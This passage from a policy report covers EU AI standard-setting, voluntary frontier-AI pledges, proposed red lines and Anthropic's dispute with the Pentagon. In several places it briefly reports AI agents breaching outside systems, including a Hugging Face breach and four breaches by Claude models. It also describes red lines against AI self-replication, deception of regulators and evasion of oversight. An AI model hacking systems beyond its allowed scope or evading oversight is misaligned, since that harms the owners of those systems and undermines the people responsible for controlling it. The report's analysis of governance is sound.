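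That difference affects what counts as acceptable, because a company that is managing risks to itself can weigh harm to other people against its own profit. The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 began a separate European standard, borrowing from the international text where it fitted. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Having a text ready let companies frame the discussion but not decide the outcome, because the Commission could refuse to cite the resulting standard.

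### Delay as a tactic

Several of Gornet's interviewees believed that some large companies would prefer an empty standard or none at all. One said that a member can spend three hours on a single paragraph and keep coming back to it until the other experts give up and leave.

A large company can pay lawyers and auditors to show compliance without a standard, so it can wait out a deadlock more easily than a small one. That gives it leverage in negotiations over the text, even though it too would benefit from the legal certainty of a finished standard.

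An engineer may also resist a precise requirement for an innocent reason, simply doubting that two laboratories would get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a model can give different answers to the same input, that small changes in the data can sharply reduce performance, and that tests for bias depend on the setting. One member who wanted proper standards also warned Gornet that precise but badly chosen requirements could seriously harm the industry.

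Smaller organisations sometimes gain influence by taking on the committee's work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management standards. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The head of a small company told Gornet that the balance of power with large groups changed once people saw who was "holding the reins" of a subject.

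Interviews can reveal tactics that minutes leave out, but they cannot show how often the tactics work. Members have a motive to blame lobbying for the arguments they lost and credit their expertise for those they won. Ten of Gornet's 16 interviewees joined through the French body, so members from elsewhere might describe the committee differently. Wei, Ezell and colleagues also used interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in AI governance that *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites.

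### Why seats are a poor measure of influence

A seat count treats a member who never speaks the same as the editor who writes the draft. It also doesn't reflect that national bodies cast the votes, so ten colleagues spread across ten delegations may help shape ten votes, while ten in the same delegation may help shape only one.

Counting industry members as one group also obscures the fact that they often disagree. Small firms tend to want specific instructions, while large ones prefer room to choose their own methods. Gornet notes that Chinese companies can side with academics to block American proposals. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee.

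A log of comments on each draft would be much more informative if it showed who proposed each change, who employed them and whether the editor accepted it. Suppose editors accepted 60% of companies' requests and 20% of civil society groups' requests (these figures are invented). Companies might have more influence, or they might mostly have asked for minor corrections. To find out, a researcher would need to compare requests of similar importance, such as those to make a threshold stricter or looser. The log should also include proposals that never reached a draft, because the drafts don't show what was blocked.

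JTC 21's online platform holds minutes, proposals and other working documents, but lists members by national body, not by employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not go to outsiders.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for members' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission said it did not hold them. In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the names of members' employers and consultants' clients, along with the committee's working documents, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

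The Commission replied that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to such standards, but the Commission considers that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes. It also objected that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning industry members, but it hardly applies to naming their employers, which would exclude nobody.

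In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* treated the agendas, minutes and list of participants as unresolved. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

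The Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct, not whether companies had undue influence over the drafts, so the finding does not rule out such influence.

### Late standards and the case for Commission-written rules

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 then missed the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025 and a later one in August 2025. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act in the Official Journal.

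Members blame slow procedures and a shortage of active experts, as well as obstruction. One told Gornet that it took two years to write the two paragraphs that launched the trustworthiness framework. The committee also chose an ambitious design, with one standard covering every subject in the Commission's request.

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argued in 2025 that the Commission should use the delay to take over part of the work. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* sets out their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would keep the work they do well, such as making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would lead an open process to write "common specifications" where a company's interests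 conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the question is politically contested. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and they give companies the same presumption of conformity as standards do.

The proposal would move the choice of acceptable risk to an accountable public body, and member states would have to approve the specifications. But it might change less than Yeung and Shaw hope. Gornet's interviewees doubted that the Commission had enough technical staff and expected it to turn to the same experts. One thought the Commission could at least limit lobbying by choosing people it trusted. Another objected that this would abandon the consensus that gives a standard its legitimacy. The Act also allows common specifications only in certain cases, such as when the standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights, so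 the Commission would probably have to write them in a hurry. Gornet knew of only three earlier examples, all for medical devices.

Common specifications could also serve as a fallback, which would reduce the incentive to block a draft. But in its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it did not plan to use them, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was considering guidance to fill the gap.

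Legislators set fixed dates for the high-risk duties to take effect. If the standards are not ready by then, companies will have to judge for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, using whatever guidance the Commission has issued, and defend that judgement if a regulator asks.

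## Voluntary pledges from Seoul to the White House Accord

A government and a few companies can finish a pledge in weeks because it doesn't need a committee vote or a notice in an official journal. Governments have announced four prominent pledges on frontier AI since 2023. Only the one from the 2024 Seoul summit calls for companies to set safety thresholds.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
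|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Biden administration | Britain and South Korea | Trump administration | France |
| Companies | 7 in July, 8 more in September | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Notable absences | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Nvidia, DeepSeek | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | Google, Meta, the US and Chinese governments |
| Safety thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None | None |
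| Who sets the level | Nobody | The company, with some outside input | Nobody so far | National authorities, if they have a standard |
| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty, but the company should explain changes of approach | No penalty | No penalty |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all four.

According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, the Biden administration negotiated the 2023 commitments with developers in two rounds. (The "accord" in that title is the 2023 text, not the 2026 one.) Companies promised eight practices, including protecting the weights of unreleased models and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The commitments required companies to look for dangers but set no test result at which they had to stop.

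### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Nine were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Governments at the Seoul summit separately promised to work on their own thresholds.

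Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", outside evaluators' results.

Under Clause II of the Seoul commitments, a company must set the threshold at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, then check how close a model is to that threshold and whether it has crossed it. The threshold can be based on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided someone can tell whether the model has crossed it. The company should explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but the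 company makes the final decision on where to set the threshold.

Under Clause III, companies agree to explain how their safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. Under Clause IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

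Clause IV is the strongest promise in any of the four pledges, but a company would rarely have to act on it. Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model gives such help. The company adds filters, its staff judge the remaining risk tolerable, and it releases the model. It has kept its promise even if the staff were too optimistic. To break clause IV, it would have to release a model whose remaining risk its own staff had judged intolerable, and outsiders would probably learn of this only from a leak.

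A company can also change the threshold. The introduction to the commitments says that companies' approaches "may evolve", in which case they need only publish the change and their reasons. Clauses V and VI, on investing in better methods and assigning staff and resources, don't specify amounts, so they would be hard to break.

Clause VII requires companies to tell the public how they are carrying out the first six clauses, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if publication would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". For example, the number of operations used to train a model would interest competitors, but it would also help outsiders judge which models a compute threshold covers. Each company weighs the commercial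 harm against the public benefit itself, although it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

Companies should still share withheld information with trusted actors "as appropriate". These actors include a company's home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 16 signatories had its headquarters in Britain, so the pledge gave the British government, which had helped to arrange it, no special claim to their confidential information. A company could choose to treat Britain's AI Security Institute as a trusted actor.

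Finally, companies pledge in clause VIII to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public help assess a model's risks and the company's framework. A company that involves none of these groups can comply by saying so.

### The White House Accord's four layers

The Accord is the popular name for a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

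1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
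4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone in the first three layers and make sure that problems are fixed.

The wording on hacking followed the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, including four by Claude models, as Mascellino notes.

None of the layers includes a threshold. A company has to monitor how good its models are at hacking, but it doesn't have to act when they reach any particular level of ability. The internal team and the auditor both judge whether controls are operating "as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. An auditor could therefore find that the monitoring works and have no grounds to object to the level of hacking ability it shows.

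Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might have grounds to pursue one that breaks a public promise.

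Two months later, on 3 December 2026, the companies and the chairs of a task force Trump had set up agreed deadlines for four of the Accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

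Each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the control standards and board reviews have January dates. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

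Companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have to agree on the minimum. The January standards could matter more than the Accord because they could specify what a control must detect and what a company must do next. Under the Accord, the companies meet regularly to establish standards, so if the standards include a threshold, the six companies it applies to will probably have helped choose it.

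### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, and about 50 people joined by video. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on, but does not repeat the promise to set thresholds or to stop. Signatories instead commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. On paper, this moves the choice of threshold from the company to a public body. But it adds little where the authority lets developers choose their own thresholds, as American states and the EU do, and nothing where no standard exists.

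Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much more cautious. In the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could keep that promise without changing anything.

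The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover unreleased research models, which Europe's rules may not. But the Call gives no criteria for when to use them, and OpenAI's staff could already stop the tests before the Hugging Face breach.

Governments also promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and recognised a need for clearer law on who is responsible for large-scale damage. Signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with warning systems.

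### What pledges have in their favour

The Accord came ten weeks after the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, Illinois's auditors will work under rules on competence, conflicts of interest and publication that the Accord's four layers don't include. Legislatures can also move quickly when they already have a draft to work from. California's SB 53 was signed into law less than three months after the bill was rewritten.

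A pledge can also cover companies that no single legislature governs, since a national law can only reach foreign developers that do business in that country. The Seoul signatories came from six countries and included one Chinese company.

Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but says it leaves questions open. A public promise at least gives journalists and campaigners something to check. On 1 January 2027, anyone can ask six companies who their auditors are. The auditors' conclusions will be harder to check because, under the four layers, the reports go to a board committee and not to the public.

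The case against pledges is that they mostly record what the signatories were already willing to do. The texts provide some direct evidence. The Seoul commitments restate the eight practices from 2023 almost word for word and call them "current best practices", and the Paris Call ties outside testing to "existing practices". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published a safety framework before the Seoul summit, so the duty to write one required little new work from them.

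But it was new for some others, such as Samsung and Naver, so the criticism fits the leading developers better than the rest. The Accord also requires its signatories to hire an auditor, whereas Seoul's signatories were to consider independent evaluations "as appropriate".

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, even though it required nothing new. Perhaps they objected to the shutdown promise or to complying with national standards, or did not want to sign something their own government had not signed. The last reason cannot be the whole explanation, because four other American companies did sign.

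### Which Seoul promises became law

Supporters say that pledges prepare the way for legislation. The Seoul commitments now offer a test of this claim, because California, New York and Illinois have since legislated and the EU has approved its Code of Practice.

| Seoul clause | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Publish summaries of assessments at release | Assess systemic risks and report to the AI Office |
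| II. Set thresholds | Describe them; the developer chooses the level | Define and justify them; the developer chooses the level |
| III. Explain safeguards | Describe them, including security for weights | Put them in place |
| IV. Stop if risk stays too high | No such rule, but fines for breaking one's own framework | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| V. Improve methods | Review the framework every year | Match best practice or better |
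| VI. Assign responsibility | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibility within the company |
| VII. Be transparent | Publish the framework, with redactions for trade secrets | Send full documents to the AI Office; publish summaries where necessary |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Only for outside evaluators | Outside evaluation in some circumstances |

Most of the clauses have some legal counterpart, which supports the pledges' defenders. Some counterparts are firmer than the original clauses. Under clause VII, a company need not disclose that it has withheld something. California lets developers redact trade secrets without weighing the benefit to society, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

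The American state laws left out the two parts of the pledge that would have constrained developers most. None of the three states made the promise to stop a legal duty. New York's release ban came closest, but Governor Hochul had it removed. Fines for breaking a framework can enforce the promise only if the company wrote it into its framework and has not since removed it. Clause II also required developers to seek input on where to set thresholds, but the states do not. The laws mainly require developers to have thresholds and describe them, which companies had already agreed to do.

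The pledge may have caused little of this. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which already required safety protocols, in February 2024, three months before the summit. European negotiators had agreed the main duties behind the Code in December 2023. Legislators and summit organisers could both have borrowed from the frameworks that companies were already publishing. The strongest evidence of the pledge's influence would be a legislator or drafter who cited Seoul as the reason for a clause, or a company that dropped its opposition because it had already signed.

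Governments can also make legal duties voluntary again. Three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden's executive order required developers to report safety test results. Trump revoked it in 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order creating a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. American policy had gone from a pledge to a legal duty and back again in under three years. The duty was easy to remove because it rested on an executive order, which the next president could cancel without the vote needed to repeal the state laws.

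The Accord's signatories accepted that it "may" eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the text was "a start". But Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes. A pledge can also make a law less likely, because the law's opponents can argue that the companies have already dealt with the problem. In the bargaining model, this would weaken the backstop, which would in turn weaken the next voluntary deal.

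### Civil society, inside and outside

No civil society organisation signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or the Accord. The Accord emerged from a closed-door lunch between Trump and technology executives, according to the Reuters report *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The public took no part, but its views concerned politicians. A Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and midterm elections were five weeks away.

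The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four civil society signatories: LawZero, the research organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired a working group on the EU's Code; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute of international relations. Their signatures show that they supported the final text, but not whether they influenced it, for example by helping to add the passages on whistleblowers or shutdown. Another French group, CeSIA, told Stanciuc that the Call lacked teeth.

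Groups that do not take part in the negotiations can also go to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, they allege that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law and argue that the company is not excused because its agents acted autonomously.

A second, far more ambitious suit seeks a court order blocking further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), all of which had signed the Accord six weeks earlier. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as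 Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

A win for the plaintiffs would restrain these companies more than any threshold they have agreed to, but winning will be hard. Although California's unfair competition law lets a court order a business to stop an unfair practice, a private plaintiff generally has to show it has lost money or property. A judge may also think a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry.

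Even a small chance that the suit succeeds can affect negotiations, because it makes refusing a deal riskier for the companies. In the earlier bargaining example, a 5% chance of a binding rule would raise the strictness of a voluntary agreement from 0.30 to 0.32. The suit came too late to influence the Accord or the Paris Call, but it could influence the standards due in January, for instance if the companies want to show a court that they already have adequate controls. It could also leave regulators less informed. If executives' public warnings become evidence against their companies, their lawyers will advise them to give fewer, and regulators already depend on developers for much of what they know.

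### What the texts leave out

Nobody outside the talks can apply the test for drift to any of the four pledges, because the convenors did not publish first drafts. In the Seoul commitments, for example, a company may have asked for the words "as appropriate", or a British official may have included them from the start. The authorship is also unclear. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the Seoul commitments as a private-sector company's proposal, although two governments announced them. The label may just reflect who made the promises.

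A published pledge also leaves out the proposals that failed. If someone suggested a common threshold for the Accord and one company refused, the published text would look the same as if nobody had raised the subject. Similarly, Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, and the texts don't show whether it declined or the White House never asked it to sign.

The texts also don't record what else the parties wanted from each other. On the day of the Accord, Trump repeated that he supported rapidly expanding data centres, which the companies need. Brockman and his wife had given a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with the president. Bargainers in laboratory experiments do trade policy concessions for money, but neither Trump's support nor the donation shows that anyone did so here. Trump had supported data centres before the lunch, and the couple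 may have had many reasons to donate.

Published copies of the Paris Call differ, which gives a small glimpse of how the text changed. The Canadian government's copy names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the signatories want immediate results. The French and Dutch copies add "verification". The lists of signatories differ too. Canada's has six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company or the extra word. Someone may have persuaded the others to add verification late in the negotiations, or an official in Ottawa may have posted an old version.

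## Red lines: which were proposed, adopted or refused

Each of those pledges produced a published text, but many proposed limits on AI never do, and studying only finished agreements would miss what stopped the others. Red lines are useful for studying failed proposals because scientists and campaigners usually publish the ones they want before any government has agreed to them. A company could not satisfy a red line by adding a filter, as it can with most capability thresholds.

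### Lists from scientists and campaigners

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named five red lines. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models, and to close their markets to countries whose rules failed an international audit. Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the signatories presented the list to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI.

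A much larger campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), followed at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run it, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as a company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The organisers offer examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular one, and they leave the wording to scientists and diplomats.

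| | Beijing statement, March 2024 | Examples in the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | No system able to do it without explicit human approval and help | No developing systems that can do it without explicit human authorisation |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No system that substantially helps people design them | No deploying systems that help develop them |
| Cyberattacks | No system able to carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
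| Loss of control | No undue power-seeking, and no consistent deception of designers or regulators about the other red lines | No developing systems that people cannot shut down at once |
| Use by states | Not covered | No AI control of nuclear launches, no killing without meaningful human control, no mass surveillance or social scoring |
| Deadline | None | End of 2026 |

The Global Call's examples also cover mass manipulation, the safety of children and AI that passes itself off as human.

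On cyberattacks and weapons, the scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out the ability itself, whereas the Global Call's examples rule out releasing or deploying a system that has it. The Global Call's version is considerably weaker, and no company had to negotiate for the change. The campaigners may have wanted wording that more governments could accept, since they describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A ban on the ability to carry out cyberattacks would also have soon been out of date, since OpenAI's Astra may have had that ability by August 2026.

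The Hugging Face breach shows how hard either version would be to apply. Under the Beijing statement, the breach would count only if it showed that the agents could cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the statement does not define "serious". Under the Global Call's example, lawyers could argue that OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released them, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure.

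In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter demand, which Hinton and Bengio also signed. The demand, which also has no deadline, would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop, from New York to Singapore. They ran or helped to run the workshops themselves, so this overlap is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. A longer list of areas would have done little to bring an agreement on red lines closer, because the difficult part is deciding where each line lies and who checks compliance.

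The campaign asked for red lines to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its own plan for that date called only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by a group of willing governments that they would begin them. As of early December, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

### The thresholds that governments promised at Seoul

The day after 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to set their own thresholds, 27 countries and the EU committed to developing shared ones. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or self-replication. The United States, Britain, France and India signed. China took part in the discussions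 but, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes, did not sign.

The press release's headline calls this a "commitment", but the text says only that countries had "set the ambition" of developing proposals in time for the next summit, in France.

That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI with no thresholds in it. About 60 countries signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain. Britain, which had announced the Seoul promise nine months earlier, complained that the Paris text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. India's summit a year later focused on access to AI and its benefits for development, and also set no thresholds. The Global Call's organisers had suggested that states endorse some initial red lines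 there. Their account of progress since the launch mentions a meeting they held in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement.

The promise lapsed without anyone having to refuse it, because each host chose its own agenda, no official body was responsible for writing the proposals, and governments faced no penalty for doing nothing. American policy had also changed with the new president. The EU and the American states later left developers to answer the question that the 27 countries had promised to answer together.

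### What the UN Secretary-General asked for

António Guterres revived the idea of common rules on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant "common baselines for frontier AI systems" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These reports mention no capability or level of risk that he would forbid.

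States had a chance to discuss such rules in July 2026, when governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI had warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. But the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported.

Guterres asked for one definite red line, a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 he urged states to conclude the treaty by 2026, but in late November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so any military power can block a result.

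Many governments also want investment and computing power from these talks. The Barbados summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges investment in AI for the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computing chips. A government without a frontier developer has little to lose from a strict threshold and might support one in return for computing power. But most of the countries that could block a strict threshold are also the ones that have the chips.

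### Prohibitions that became law in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a legislature adopting red lines. The Commission proposed banning four practices in April 2021, and the 2024 law bans eight. Seven of the bans cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, indiscriminately collecting facial images, inferring emotions at work or school, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion. The eighth concerns police use of live biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The bans took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators extended the list in July 2026.

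None of these bans limits how capable a model may be, so they place a fairly light burden on frontier developers. The ban on live identification was much harder to agree on because it restricts the governments that had to approve it.

The Commission's first draft contained three exceptions. Police could use live identification to look for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 32 categories of crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In December 2022 the Council wanted broader exceptions, including one for threats to critical infrastructure. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban the practice without exceptions.

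The final text has three exceptions again. The list of crimes has 16 categories instead of 32, and each crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need permission from a court or an independent authority, which they can get afterwards in an emergency, and must assess the effect on fundamental rights. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

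Whether the red line weakened depends on the starting point. The final law is much closer to the governments' position than the Parliament's text was, but it is also closer to the Parliament's position than the Commission's draft was. A test for drift should start from the Commission's draft, which came first, and by that measure the Parliament did rather well against the parties that would have to obey the rule. The Parliament also got only part of the ban it wanted on emotion recognition. It wanted the ban to cover policing, border control, work and school, but the final version covers only work and school.

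The governments also kept a broader exemption from the Act for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not have settled the dispute that began in Washington in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In that dispute, the government refused limits that the developer wanted. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a chronology, most of it undisputed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

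That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a similar clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and called its concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using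 Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces operate. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department phoned for permission, which in his view gave a supplier a say in live operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may turn down military work but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This objection is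 serious because voters did not choose Amodei, and another supplier might use the same power to impose much worse conditions.

Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could safely do. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The reliability objection could cease to apply as models improve, so that limit was less absolute than a true red line. According to the Global Call, over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

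Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. She also thought it inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with a law for essential suppliers and then call the company a danger.

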